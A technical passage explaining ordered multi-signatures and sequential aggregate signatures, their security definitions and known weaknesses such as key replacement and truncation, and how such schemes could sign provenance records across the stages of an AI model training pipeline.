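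Swapping the two keys leaves the *S* part at 100. The Trainer's key now enters with exponent 4 + 1·9 = 13 and the Curator's with 2 + 2·5 = 12, so the second pairing contributes 25·6 = 150. The total is 250, which wraps around to 48. The check compares *g*^48 with *g*^72 and fails.

This example is for illustration only. It prints every secret, and the group is so small that anyone could find the secrets from the public keys by trying at most 101 powers.

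It also shows why signers must keep their random numbers secret. Someone who knew that the total was 6 could multiply *Q* by (*U*₁/*U*₂)^6, which is *g*^(6·(5 − 9)) or *g*^−24. That turns *g*^72 into *g*^48, and the swapped list passes. The attacker needs only the public keys and the number 6, so a signer with a faulty random number generator could lose its protection against reordering even if its secret key never leaked.

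### What the proof covers

In the security definition, the attacker controls every signer except one and can ask that signer to sign any message in any place. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature in which the honest signer appears to have signed message *m* in place *i*, when that signer never did so. This also rules out combining a signature by A and B with one by C and D on the same message to make a signature by A, B, C and D, because C never signed in place three. The definition does not cover who signs immediately before or after the honest signer.

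Boldyreva and colleagues prove that a successful forger would give a way to solve CDH. The solver receives *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* and has to find *g*^(*ab*). It guesses the place *k* in which the forgery will show the honest signer, and builds that signer's public key so that *S* = *g*^*a* and

*t* + *iu* = *t*′ + *au*′(*i* − *k*),

where it knows *t*′ and *u*′ but not *a*. In place *k* the unknown *a* drops out. If the forgery is in that place, the solver can strip off the ordering factor and everyone else's contributions, which leaves *H*(*m*)^*a*. In the other places *a* remains, and this lets the solver answer the forger's signing requests without knowing it.

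The solver can get from *H*(*m*)^*a* to *g*^(*ab*) only if it has built *g*^*b* into the value of *H*(*m*). It can do this only because the proof treats *H* as a random oracle and lets the solver choose the oracle's answers. A real hash function is a fixed public program whose outputs nobody can change during an attack.

The forger's chance of success is at most *N* · 2.718 · (*q* + 1) times the solver's, where *N* is the maximum number of signers and *q* is the number of signatures the forger requests. For five signers and 999 requests, the factor is about 13,600, a loss of less than 14 bits of security. That loss is tolerable for a pipeline whose parties sign rarely, but it would be much larger for a router that signs billions of packets.

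### Putting the place in the message

More generally, any aggregate signature scheme can record order if the *i*-th signer signs the message together with the number *i*, written *m*‖*i*. The user then works out what each party should have signed from its place in the list. If someone swaps the Curator and the Trainer, the user checks for the Curator's signature on *m*‖3, but the Curator signed only *m*‖2, so the check fails. This fixes the 2020 scheme of Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran, whose check ignores the order.

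With BLS signatures, the recipe gives an ordered scheme in which each signature and each public key is a single group element. The place numbers also make all the signed messages different, as the 2003 security proof requires. Each check takes *n* + 1 pairings. Boldyreva and colleagues concede that their own signatures are longer than these, but argue that a router cannot handle a number of pairings that grows with the path.

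Their scheme needs three pairings for a path of any length. The *n* keys must also be multiplied together, but the exponents on the *U*ᵢ are only the numbers 1 to *n*. Even for a hundred signers, these powers take about as much computation as three full-length exponentiations. When the recipe is applied to the 2006 scheme of Lu and colleagues, described in the 2007 paper as the best alternative, both signing and verification need *n* additional full-length exponentiations.

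### A scheme without random oracles

Tezuka and Tanaka extend the 2020 scheme so that each party signs a pair of numbers instead of one. They then apply the recipe, with the message as the first number and the place as the second. The setup is unchanged, so *g*₁, *P*, *X*, *Y*, *Q* and *U* are now the public constants of the 2020 scheme, with *Q* = *P*^*d* for a secret number *d*. The 2007 scheme has no such secrets in its setup.

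Each signer picks four secret numbers *y*, *z*, *y*′ and *z*′ and publishes two elements of G₂:

*V* = *P*^*z* / *Q*^*y* and *W* = *P*^*z*′ / *Q*^*y*′.

*V* will carry the message and *W* the place. The signature is a triple (*A*, *B*, *C*) of elements of G₁ that starts as (*g*₁, *X*, *Y*). The signer in place *i* verifies the triple it receives, picks a fresh random *r* and replaces

- *A* by *A*^*r*,
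- *B* by (*B* · *A*^(*my* + *iy*′))^*r*,
- *C* by (*C* · *A*^(*mz* + *iz*′))^*r*.

To verify, the user first combines the public keys into two elements,

*K* = *V*₁ · *V*₂ · … · *V*ₙ and *L* = *W*₁^1 · *W*₂^2 · … · *W*ₙ^*n*,

and then checks that

*e*(*A*, *U* · *K*^*m* · *L*) · *e*(*B*, *Q*) = *e*(*C*, *P*).

As in the 2020 scheme, every term that contains *d* cancels for an honest signature. Swapping two signers changes *L* but not *K*, so only *L* records the order. The user must also reject repeated keys, a message equal to zero and any triple with *A* = 1. Without that last rule, the triple (1, 1, 1) would pass verification for every message and every list of signers.

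Like the 2020 scheme, the new one is secure under the SXDH assumption, under which *g*^(*ab*) looks random to anyone who sees only *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*. The assumption fails for a symmetric pairing like the one in the 2007 scheme, because anyone can test whether *h* = *g*^(*ab*) by checking whether *e*(*g*^*a*, *g*^*b*) = *e*(*g*, *h*). SXDH therefore requires two different groups with no efficient map between them, since such a map would allow the same test.

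The proof first shows that a forged ordered signature is also a forgery against the underlying sequential aggregate scheme, because it contains the honest signer's apparent approval of a pair (*m*, *i*) that it never signed. The solver then divides out the other signers' contributions, leaving a forgery against an ordinary one-party signature that Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran had proved secure under SXDH. This step requires the other signers' secret keys, so the proof assumes that each party proved knowledge of its secret key at registration.

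The message is a number modulo *p*, and the scheme never hashes into a group, so no step requires control over a hash function's outputs. If the signers derive that number from a digest, the hash function only needs to be collision-resistant.

### Collapsing the list of keys

*K* and *L* depend on the signers and their order but not on the message, so a user who checks many signatures from the same signers in the same order can compute them once and reuse them. Tezuka and Tanaka call this public-key aggregation, and it reduces a list of public keys of any length to two group elements. They have in mind a network in which large numbers of packets follow one path. A user who checks one release signed by five parties saves almost nothing, since computing *K* and *L* takes only a few multiplications and small powers.

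A user who receives *K* and *L* without the list can't tell which keys went into them, how many there were, or in what order. For a single signer in place one, *K* is that signer's *V* and *L* is its *W*. An attacker could therefore sign alone, present its own public key as the "collapsed key of the five parties", and pass the check without the Curator or the Trainer taking part. The check establishes the order only if the user computes *K* and *L* from a list it trusts, or recomputes them from that list and finds that they match the values it received.

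Collapsing is less special to the 2025 scheme than its authors suggest. They note that a small modification would add it to the 2007 scheme, whose check uses the keys only through the products of the *S*ᵢ and of the *T*ᵢ*U*ᵢ^*i*. But they consider it unlikely for the 2020 scheme with places attached, because the verifier there needs the product of all *V*ᵢ^(*m*‖*i*), which it cannot compute from the product of the *V*ᵢ alone. Two products are enough, though, if *m*‖*i* means writing the place in a fixed number of bits after the message. As a number, *m*‖*i* is then 2^*k* · *m* + *i*, where *k* is the number of bits, and the product splits into

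(*V*₁ · … · *V*ₙ)^(2^*k* · *m*) · (*V*₁^1 · *V*₂^2 · … · *V*ₙ^*n*).

Neither product in brackets depends on the message, so this list also reduces to two elements, and each signer's public key needs only one element. This leaves *k* fewer bits for the message, and eight bits would be ample for a pipeline. If the signers instead hash *m* and *i* together, the exponents no longer have this form and the list can't be reduced this way.

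### Sizes and costs

The table lists pairing-based ordered schemes. "With places" means that each party signs *m*‖*i* in an aggregate scheme that doesn't record order by itself. Sizes are in group elements, and *n* is the number of signers.

| Scheme | Assumption | Public key | Signature | Pairings per verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS aggregate of 2003, with places | co-CDH, random oracle | 1 | 1 | *n* + 1 |
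| Boldyreva and colleagues, 2007 | CDH, random oracle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ordered scheme of 2013 | CDH | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordered scheme of 2014 | CDH | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pointcheval and Sanders, 2016, with places | Interactive | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran, 2020, with places | SXDH | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tezuka and Tanaka, 2025 | SXDH | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The 2013 and 2014 schemes also avoid random oracles, and CDH is a weaker assumption than SXDH. But their public parameters include three elements plus one for every bit of the message, or 259 for a 256-bit digest. The number of public elements in the 2025 scheme doesn't depend on message length.

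The element counts are only a rough guide because element sizes differ between schemes. In 2007, an element of the usual symmetric group took about 512 bits, or 237 with a rarer type of curve, so a signature in Boldyreva and colleagues' scheme took 1,024 or 474 bits. These sizes gave a security level of about 2^80 operations, which is too low for new systems today. On BLS12-381, a curve widely used for pairings, a G₁ element takes 48 bytes and a G₂ element takes 96. A signature in the 2025 scheme would take 144 bytes on this curve and a collapsed key 192, compared with 48 bytes for a BLS aggregate signature.

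The Pointcheval–Sanders scheme has the shortest signatures with a constant number of pairings, but it depends on an interactive assumption made for the purpose. The history of the 2007 paper shows the risk of such assumptions. The paper's first version proposed the ordered multi-signature and a second scheme, which used a name or network address as the public key and based its security on a new assumption. Hwang and colleagues showed in 2009 that the assumption was false and the second scheme insecure, so Boldyreva and colleagues replaced it with a corrected one. The ordered multi-signature was unaffected because it depends on the much older CDH problem.

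For five signers, BLS with places looks like the strongest candidate in the table. It has the shortest signature, signing uses no random numbers that could leak, and the setup leaves no secrets to erase. However, it needs six pairings instead of three, and its security proof relies on a random oracle. The 2025 scheme makes more sense for long chains, for users who check very many signatures from one chain, or for anyone who wants a proof without a random oracle.

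### Order without pairings

Ordering does not require pairings. The RSA-based sequential scheme of 2004 has a check that depends on order, although its signatures are long. More recent work does the same with Schnorr signatures, which need only an ordinary group. A Schnorr signer with secret key *x* and public key *g*^*x* picks a random *r*, computes *R* = *g*^*r*, hashes *R*, the public key and the message to a number *c*, and publishes *R* and *z* = *r* + *cx*. The verifier checks that *g*^*z* = *R* · (*g*^*x*)^*c*.

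The motivation came from *CaSCaDE* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2023), which uses satellites to prove that a certain amount of time has passed. A message relayed through a known sequence of satellites must have travelled for at least as long as light takes to cover the distance. In the simplest version, described in *Proofs of sequential communication delays from physical assumptions and their applications* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2025), each satellite signs the message together with all earlier signatures, so the proof grows with every hop. The paper suggests an ordered multi-signature or a sequential aggregate signature as a compact replacement. The second suggestion is too broad, because several sequential schemes, including those of 2006 and 2020, do not verify the order unless the signers include their positions.

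*CaSCaDE* presented the first ordered multi-signature based on a form of the discrete logarithm problem, and *Universally Composable Interactive and Ordered Multi-signatures* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. The scheme produces constant-size signatures and adapts MuSig2, a Schnorr multi-signature from 2021. Schnorr signers can add their values of *z* together only if they all use the same *c*, and *c* depends on everybody's randomness, so they must exchange random contributions before anyone can sign. MuSig2 moves this exchange into a preparatory phase that can take place before the message exists. The ordered version likewise needs only one round once the message is known, and its computation after the preparatory phase doesn't depend on the number of signers.

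They prove that an attacker cannot obtain a signature that changes the relative order of the honest signers, a guarantee they describe as stronger than that of earlier definitions. They also prove the scheme secure in the universal composability framework, which covers schemes running alongside arbitrary other protocols. Tezuka and Tanaka observe that this scheme, too, could easily support collapsed keys, with the product of all the public keys as the short key. That product is the same in any order, so a user would still need the ordered list from elsewhere.

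The proof uses a random oracle and the algebraic one-more discrete logarithm assumption. Roughly, this assumes that an attacker can have a helper solve some number of discrete logarithms, showing how it built each element it asks about, and still be unable to solve one more than the helper did. This is a stronger assumption than that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. *Ordered Multi-Signatures from the DL Assumption* (Hara, Tanaka and Tezuka, 2026) generalises the construction and obtains the first ordered scheme that needs only the plain discrete logarithm assumption, again with a random oracle.

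These schemes use simpler mathematics but would make a training pipeline less flexible. In MuSig2, each signer needs random contributions from all the others before it can sign, and the ordered version presumably has the same requirement. The Publisher would then have to contribute before the Collector could sign, perhaps months before anyone had trained a model. With the pairing-based schemes, the Collector can sign without knowing who will sign later.

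## What does a valid signing order prove, and what can still be changed?

A proof that nobody can forge an ordered multi-signature rules out only what it defines as forgery. Boldyreva and colleagues define a forgery as a valid signature that shows an honest signer in a position where it never signed that message. Tezuka and Tanaka use the same definition in 2025. They record each message the honest signer signs, paired with its position, and the attacker wins only with a pair that is not in the record.

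A signer's place in the sequence depends on how many keys came before, not whose they were. A valid signature therefore carries a position guarantee, which means that an honest signer signed this message at this place. A user checking provenance would also want a history guarantee, which means that the honest signer endorsed the exact list of earlier signers and messages.

Boldyreva and colleagues acknowledge the difference in two remarks. In the first, someone alters data in transit and tells the third signer to sign in place ten and the tenth to sign in place three. The resulting signature may still be valid, and it would not count as a forgery. Their scheme prevents this only because each signer must verify the signature so far before adding to it. In the second remark, a dishonest signer turns a valid signature by keys 1, 2 and 3 into one by keys 1′, 2 and 3′, using its own keys for 1′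 and 3′. This isn't a forgery either, since signer 2 did sign in place two.

They consider this acceptable for routers. When locating faults, the main concern is to keep an honest router from appearing further upstream than it is, whoever its neighbours are. When checking a packet's path, the routers already know the approved paths. Provenance is different because much of what the user wants to learn is who the earlier parties were. A user would notice a strange key if they already held an approved list of keys, one for each place, but not if they took the list from the record itself.

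### Replacing a signer

In the 2007 scheme, replacing a key takes one line of algebra. Suppose the first signer has the secret key (*s*, *t*, *u*) and wants to appear under another key with secrets (*s*′, *t*′, *u*′). It waits until everyone has signed, leaves *R* as it is and replaces *Q* by

*Q* · *H*(*m*)^(*s*′ − *s*) · *R*^((*t*′ + *u*′) − (*t* + *u*)).

The first new factor exchanges the two signatures on the message, and the second exchanges the two contributions that fix the place. A signer in place *i* can do the same with *t* + *iu* instead of *t* + *u*.

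In the earlier toy example with 101 group elements, the Curator signed first with the secrets (3, 2, 5) and the Trainer second with (7, 4, 9). The result was *Q* = *g*^72 and *R* = *g*^6, with *H*(*m*) = *g*^10. Let the Curator switch to the key (8, 1, 2). The exponent of *Q* becomes

72 + 10·(8 − 3) + 6·((1 + 2) − (2 + 5)) = 72 + 50 − 24 = 98.

A user who lists the new key first and the Trainer second computes 10·(8 + 7) = 150 from the *S* part of the keys and (3 + 22)·6 = 150 from the rest. The sum is 300, which wraps around to 98, so the signature passes.

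The Trainer took no part in this, yet it now appears to have signed after a party it may never have heard of. A data supplier facing a lawsuit could use this trick to replace itself with a shell company. Registration doesn't prevent the swap, because the supplier knows both secret keys and can prove that it does. However, the supplier can't replace itself with an honest stranger without that stranger's secret key.

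The 2025 scheme allows the same change. The signer multiplies *B* and *C* by suitable powers of *A*, which it can compute from its old and new secrets. With BLS signatures on *m*‖*i*, the signer divides out its old signature and multiplies in the new one. In all these schemes, a finished signature is a product of contributions, and each party can compute its own contribution and replace it with another.

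If each party signs a different message together with its place number, a party can use the same method to change its own statement. In a true ordered multi-signature, all parties sign one common message, so no party can change it alone.

### Removing a signer

The last signer can also remove its own signature. If it signed in place *n*, it divides *Q* by *H*(*m*)^*s* · *R*^(*t* + *nu*), which leaves a valid signature by the first *n* − 1 signers. In the toy example, the Trainer adds 10·7 + 6·22 = 202 to the exponent. This is a multiple of 101, so *Q* doesn't change, and the same pair (*Q*, *R*) verifies both as the Curator's signature alone and as the Curator's and Trainer's together. In a group of realistic size, the chance of this is negligible, so the Trainer would have to do the division.

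Shortening a chain often requires no calculation. The Curator passed (*g*^44, *g*^2) to the Trainer, and that pair is a complete and valid signature by the Curator alone. Anyone who kept a copy can present it as the whole chain. Every honest chain contains shorter honest chains, which cannot count as forgeries under the definition because each signer in them did sign in its stated place.

Removing an honest signer from the middle is harder. Suppose the Collector, Curator and Trainer signed *m* in that order, and only the Collector is dishonest. If the Collector deletes the Curator from the list, the Trainer moves up to second place, where it never signed *m*. This is a forgery under the definition, so the proof rules it out.

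The Collector could try to keep the Trainer in place three by putting another of its own keys in place two. The definition does not cover this, since the Curator no longer appears and the Trainer's place is correct. But the Collector would have to divide *Q* by the Curator's contribution, *H*(*m*)^*s* · *R*^*w*, where *w* = *t* + 2*u* comes from the Curator's secrets. The Collector can isolate this contribution for the old value of *R* from the signature that the Curator passed on. The Trainer has since multiplied *R* by *g*^*r*, with a random *r* that it keeps secret, so the Collector also needs the factor *g*^(*rw*). Computing that from *g*^*r* and *g*^*w* is the CDH problem.

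This obstacle disappears if the Trainer is dishonest too. The Trainer can start again from the Collector's signature, have an accomplice sign second in place of the Curator, and then sign third again. The Curator's honesty doesn't prevent this, because the position guarantee applies only to honest signers who are still on the list.

### Signing the whole history

The remedy is for each party to sign the full list of earlier signers and messages together with its own message. For a related scheme in which names serve as public keys, Boldyreva and colleagues say that signer *i* should sign its message followed by the name and message of every earlier signer. They also mention one-way signature chains, designed for a setting where a signer attests to exactly who came before it.

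Saxena and Soh (2008), in *One-Way Signature Chaining*, describe such chains for signers of a common message. Saxena (2009), in *A Secure Wireless Routing Protocol Using Enhanced Chain Signatures*, extends them to different messages. Write *L*ᵢ for the ordered list of the first *i* messages and public keys, and *x*ᵢ for signer *i*'s secret key. The signer verifies the signature so far and multiplies it by *H*(*L*ᵢ)^*x*ᵢ. The verifier checks that

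*e*(σ, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*L*₁), *pk*₁) · *e*(*H*(*L*₂), *pk*₂) · … · *e*(*H*(*L*ₙ), *pk*ₙ).

This construction is the 2003 BLS aggregate signature with different data hashed, so its size, number of pairings and security assumptions stay the same. Saxena estimated that signing would take under 2 milliseconds and checking a chain of 100 signers under a second. Boldyreva and colleagues object that the construction is no more efficient than existing aggregate schemes, though efficiency matters more for a router than for a user checking five signatures.

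If the Curator switches keys after the Trainer has signed, it can recompute its own contribution, but the new key also changes *L*₂, the list that the Trainer signed. The Curator would need the Trainer's BLS signature on the new list, which it can't forge. The same applies if the Curator changes its message.

One honest signer therefore prevents changes to its own entry and every earlier one, even if all the other parties conspire. If the Publisher signs last and is honest, no entry in the chain can be changed. If only the Curator is honest, the Collector's and Curator's entries cannot be changed, but the Trainer, Tuner and Publisher can still rewrite theirs together.

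The parties lose some of the efficiency of ordered multi-signatures because each now signs a different message. They can still use the 2020 scheme, with its three pairings, by signing a digest of *L*ᵢ. But they can no longer use Tezuka and Tanaka's collapsed keys, which require a common message.

If all the parties are known at the outset, they can also fix the history by putting the complete ordered list of keys into the common message and using an ordinary ordered multi-signature. Replacing or dropping anyone would then change a message that every honest party has signed. However, the Collector would have to know the future Publisher, and for a public dataset it usually doesn't.

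### The open end of the chain

The history guarantee covers only what came before each signature, so someone can still cut off the end of the chain. Fischlin and colleagues point out that even the 2004 definition, which protects the full list of predecessors, doesn't treat continuing from an intermediate signature with different signers as an attack. This is often legitimate in a training pipeline. If two companies train on the same curated dataset, both chains should begin with the same Collector and Curator.

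Cutting a chain short is still an attack in some settings, and Saxena describes one against routers. Suppose A, B, C and D have each signed an announcement of a route to A, and router F receives all four signatures. F discards those of B, C and D, adds its own to A's, and announces itself as A's direct neighbour using only genuine signatures. D then sends traffic meant for A through F, which can read or discard it.

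One-way chains prevent this if F has only the final signature, because F would need the secret keys of B, C and D to recover A's signature from the product. But if F has overheard A's original broadcast, it already has the shorter signature. Fischlin and colleagues note that their strictest definition, which counts a shortened chain as a forgery, fits only situations where the attacker never sees the intermediate signatures, for example because the honest parties encrypt them. Encrypting them doesn't help with the RSA scheme of 2004, since anyone who verifies the final signature recovers all the earlier ones.

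Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in audit logs. When a computer signs a log of its own activity, an intruder who takes over the computer wants to delete the latest entries, which may show the break-in. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) called this a truncation attack and showed that it worked against the three earlier schemes it compared. One of these schemes links its entries in a hash chain, where each value depends on the entry and on the previous value. The chain exposes deletions in the middle, but a log cut short looks just like one that was always that short. A remote server can tell the difference only if it knows how many entries there should be.

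The scheme combines aggregation with forward security. After every entry, the computer replaces its secret key with a new one from which earlier keys can't be recovered. It also adds the entry's signature to a single aggregate and erases the individual signature. An intruder therefore finds only the current key and one aggregate over the whole log. The intruder can keep that aggregate or start a new one, but can't remove the last few signatures from it without having or being able to recreate them.

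This protection depends on erasing the individual signatures. Ma and Tsudik warn that if the computer keeps them so that users can check single entries, anyone can drop some and combine the rest into a new aggregate. They refer to an extension for that case. Erasure is hardly realistic in a training pipeline, because each party hands an intermediate signature to another company, and a Curator that publishes a dataset would normally publish the chain so far with it.

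Ma and Tsudik tested three versions of their scheme, and the two without pairings were much faster. Verifying a log of 10,000 entries took 21 and 81 seconds with those two, compared with 331 seconds with the pairing-based version, which uses BLS. Hartung later broke both faster versions in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (2017) and found flaws in their security proofs. He did not attack the pairing-based version.

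Two of Ma and Tsudik's simpler measures carry over to pipelines better than the cryptography does. Ma and Tsudik register each log when it starts, so nobody can delete the whole log and deny it existed, and they end it with a special closing entry. The five parties could register the start of a chain and agree that only a closing statement by the Publisher completes it. Users would then reject any chain without that statement.

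When a chain has no closing entry, the chain alone doesn't show why. Avizheh and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, study intruders who change a log and then crash the computer so that the damage looks like the result of an ordinary crash. Similarly, a chain that stops after the Tuner may belong to an abandoned project, or somebody may have removed the later entries. A dishonest Publisher could also leave out the Tuner by adding its own closing statement to the chain as it stood after the Trainer.

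Digests limit what an attacker can gain by truncating the sequence of signed statements. If the last remaining statement contains the base checkpoint's digest, that digest won't match the tuned weights. Truncation is most useful to an attacker when the removed stage didn't change the files, for example when an auditor added a statement that the weights had failed a safety test.

Routers have another defence, in which each signer names the next. If the Trainer's statement names the Tuner as recipient, a chain that ends with the Trainer is visibly incomplete. Saxena objects that each router must know its neighbours and prepare a separate announcement for each. A Trainer working under contract can easily name the Tuner, but the Curator of a public dataset can't name everyone who will download it.

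No signature scheme can reveal a party that handles the files without signing. The equivalent in routing is what Saxena calls a repeating attack, in which a router forwards a message unchanged and nobody knows it was there. If a contractor altered the curated dataset on its way to the Trainer, the digests would not match, but if it only copied the dataset, it would leave no trace in the chain.

### Would ordinary signatures do as well?

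Once each party signs the whole history, the order comes from the signed content rather than from the algebra of the signature scheme, so five ordinary signatures could cover the same content. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) does this for two signers. The second signer's message includes the first signer's public key and signature, which ties it to a specific existing signature. Repeating this step for five parties gives the history guarantee without pairings.

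Aggregation still saves only 272 bytes for five parties, since five ordinary elliptic-curve signatures of 64 bytes take 320 bytes and the aggregate takes 48. It also makes truncation harder for someone who has only the final signature, whereas anyone can drop the last of five separate signatures. But in a pipeline, the intermediate signatures have probably circulated anyway.

With separate signatures, the user can tell which one failed, whereas a failed aggregate, as Ma and Tsudik note, shows only that at least one component is invalid. A user interested only in the dataset can also check just the first two signatures. For a chain of five, the objection to aggregation is largely right, and aggregation would be worth the trouble only with a much longer chain or very limited space.

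Including the previous signature in the hash also prevents a signer from computing its contribution before the previous signer has signed. Saxena's scheme allows this because its signers hash only messages and public keys, and the Trainer may know the Curator's message and key before the Curator signs. A dishonest Trainer could compute its contribution first, the Curator could add its own months later, and the final signature would be the same group element. The chain values of Fischlin and colleagues don't prevent this either. They include a pairing of the previous aggregate, but anyone can compute that pairing from the public keys and the earlier chain values.

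Any pairing-based scheme of this type has the same limitation. The verifier has only the final signature, so it must reconstruct everything the parties signed from messages and keys. A dishonest party could have computed the same data in advance. The 2004 RSA scheme avoids the problem because its verifier recovers each earlier signature. With ordinary signatures, the Trainer can't sign over the Curator's signature until that signature exists.

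### Order and time

Even proof that the Trainer signed after the Curator doesn't show when either signed. The five parties could write and sign the entire record in one afternoon, a year after the release, and every check would pass.

The order of signatures may also differ from the order of the work. Suppose the Trainer copies the raw dataset and trains on it while the Curator is still filtering. The Curator later signs the filtered version, and the Trainer then signs a statement naming that version as its input. The signatures are in the correct order and the digests match, but the weights come from the unfiltered data. Nobody can compute a file's digest before the file exists, so the digests show that each file existed by the time its maker signed, but they don't show which data went into the checkpoint.

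Signers can put the time in their messages. In Saxena's protocol, each router adds a timestamp, and the next router rejects the announcement if two successive times are too far apart. This exposes replayed announcements, but a dishonest signer can record any time it chooses. Boldyreva and colleagues point out that an honest signer can also record the wrong time, because a virus or a power failure can change its computer's clock.

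Better evidence of when a party signed has to come from outside the chain. If a statement includes a fresh random number from someone else, the party must have signed after receiving that number. Establishing the latest time it could have signed requires a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log that records when it first received the signature. Users also need such a record if they want to keep trusting the Trainer's older signatures after it withdraws a stolen key. *Experimenting with Server Aided Signatures* explains that the usual lists of withdrawn keys provide no secure way to distinguish signatures made before the withdrawal from those made after it. Making that distinction requires a secure timestamp on every signature.

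### Which events each method exposes

The table applies these results to the six events from the five-party pipeline. It assumes that each party signs its own stage statement, which includes the digests of what it received and produced. In the first column, each party signs its statement and its place number. In the second, it signs the whole history in an aggregate. In the third, it signs the history and the previous signature with an ordinary signature scheme.

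| Event | Position guarantee | History guarantee | Hash-linked ordinary signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file between stages | Digests in neighbouring statements differ, but a dishonest sender can later rewrite its statement to match | Digests differ, and an honest recipient's signature prevents the rewriting | As for the history guarantee |
| Someone skips a stage | Exposed only if the user knows which parties should have signed | Same | Same |
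| The stages run out of order | Exposes signatures in the wrong places, but not work done in the wrong order | Same | Same, and also shows that each signature came after the previous one |
| Someone else runs a stage and signs with its own key | Exposed if the user knows the right key; otherwise a dishonest signer can also switch keys later | Exposed if the user knows the right key; nobody can switch keys before the last honest signer | As for the history guarantee |
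| Someone rewrites the record afterwards | Not exposed if a signer changes its own statement | Exposed for everything up to the last honest signer, but not if someone cuts off the end | As for the history guarantee |
| Someone attaches a true record to the wrong weights | Exposed if the user compares the weights with the digest in the last statement | Same | Same |

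## How could the scheme be fitted to a training pipeline?

Ordered multi-signatures, as Boldyreva and colleagues define them, require every signer to sign the same message. A training pipeline has no such message, because each stage changes the artefact. When the Collector signs, nobody can yet compute the digests of the curated dataset or the weights. The five parties could instead sign, in order, one document about the whole pipeline. Alternatively, each party could sign a statement about its own stage and add the signature to a sequential aggregate.

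### One document for all the parties

If the parties sign before the work begins, the document is a run plan that can list the stages, the parties' public keys, the approved filters and the digests of the code. A valid ordered multi-signature then shows that every honest party accepted this plan in its stated place in the order. This is useful when the order of approval matters, for example if a legal reviewer has to accept the plan before the Trainer does. But the plan doesn't identify the weights, because it can't contain the digest of a file that doesn't exist yet. The signed plan also doesn't show that the parties did what they had agreed to do.

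If the parties sign after the work, the document is a release manifest, which can contain every digest from the list of sources to the released files. Each party can check its own entry before signing, no party can change the manifest alone afterwards, and the user verifies a single message. The signatures are difficult to get, because the Collector must still be reachable months later and willing to sign for training it never saw, and the collector of a public dataset may never have heard of the model. The signing order also loses most of its meaning, because it shows only who signed first after all the work was finished.

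### One statement per stage

A sequential aggregate signature lets each party sign when it finishes its work. In the definition that Tezuka and Tanaka use, a signer needs its secret key, the earlier public keys and messages, its own message and the aggregate signature so far. The messages can all differ. Many of these schemes, including that of Lu and colleagues, don't record the signing order, so the signed statements have to include it.

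The table writes out the five stage statements. It shortens each digest to four characters, whereas a SHA-256 digest has 64.

| Field | Collector | Curator | Trainer | Tuner | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and stage | 1, collection | 2, curation | 3, training | 4, tuning | 5, release |
| Signer's public key | *pk*₁ | *pk*₂ | *pk*₃ | *pk*₄ | *pk*₅ |
| Input digest | 2b7e (list of sources) | 71c4 | a95d | 08bf, and 5d27 (tuning examples) | c6e2 |
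| Output digest | 71c4 | a95d | 08bf | c6e2 | f14a |
| Code and configuration digest | 90aa | d312 | 63b8 | 4b0c | 17e9 |
| Digest of the previous statement | none | 1e05 | 8d6b | 47f9 | b230 |

The last row links the statements. The value 8d6b is the digest of the Curator's whole statement, including 1e05, so it depends on everything in the Collector's statement. Each signature therefore covers the full history before it, which gives the history guarantee.

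With BLS, each party signs its whole statement and multiplies the signature into the aggregate. The 2020 scheme of Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran also works if each party signs a number derived from the statement's digest. Tezuka and Tanaka's extension of that scheme can sign each field as a separate number. This is more complex than signing one digest of the whole statement, and the public key needs one group element per field, or 480 bytes for five fields on the BLS12-381 curve.

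The code and configuration digest has to cover many details. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training record should contain: the datasets and how the run sampled them, the scripts, the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the run's times and logs. The paper attaches these claims to the digest of the finished artefact, so nobody can pass them off as claims about another model.

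Filling in the input digest correctly is hard because training code is rarely a single script. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that many training libraries also let engineers feed new data or code into a running job, and they describe three ways to record what a job used. Data-loading libraries can log what they read, but those logs omit anything that reaches the job by another route. Low-level logs capture every file access but are hard to match to particular models and datasets. Ideally, the job declares its inputs and outputs in advance and runs in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else.

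Some teams already keep roughly similar records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a five-stage pipeline: continued pre-training, fine-tuning, conversion to Hugging Face's format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest next to its output and registers a copy centrally, so the record stays with the files even if the registry is unavailable. Such manifests could serve as stage statements if each contained the digest of the previous one and its maker signed it.

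### Checking a release

A user who downloads the release also receives the five statements and the aggregate signature. The check has six steps:

1. Hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with f14a, the output digest in the Publisher's statement.
2. Compare each stage's input with the previous stage's output. The Publisher's input c6e2 should be the Tuner's output, and so on back to 71c4.
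3. Recompute the digest of each statement and compare it with the last field of the next one.
4. Compare the public keys in the statements with keys from a source the user trusts.
5. Verify the aggregate signature, which takes six pairings with BLS.
6. Compare the stages, and the digests of their code, with a policy that lists what should have happened.

The user doesn't need the datasets or the intermediate checkpoints. In a compact format, the five statements take about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 48 bytes for the signature. Gentry and Ramzan warn of this imbalance in *Identity-Based Aggregate Signatures*.

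### A changed shard

Developers usually split a large dataset into many files, or shards. Suppose the curated dataset has 4,096 shards in a hash tree with root a95d, and someone alters one shard in storage after the Curator signs. The root of the altered dataset is d03e.

A Trainer that hashes the data before using them will notice the difference and stop. If it also has the Curator's tree, it can find the altered shard by following the mismatch down 12 levels. If it trains anyway but truthfully records d03e as its input, every user will see that this doesn't match the Curator's output, a95d.

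The check misses the alteration if the Trainer copies a95d from the Curator's statement without hashing anything. All the statements agree and the signature is valid, but the weights come from the altered data. The input digest must therefore be computed from the bytes the training job actually reads. Gan and Ghodsi's system does this by hashing batches of data as they pass through the pipeline. The complete digest is ready only after the last batch, so a mismatch may be found late in an expensive run. With a hash tree, the Trainer can instead check each shard against the signed root as it arrives.

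### A skipped safety filter

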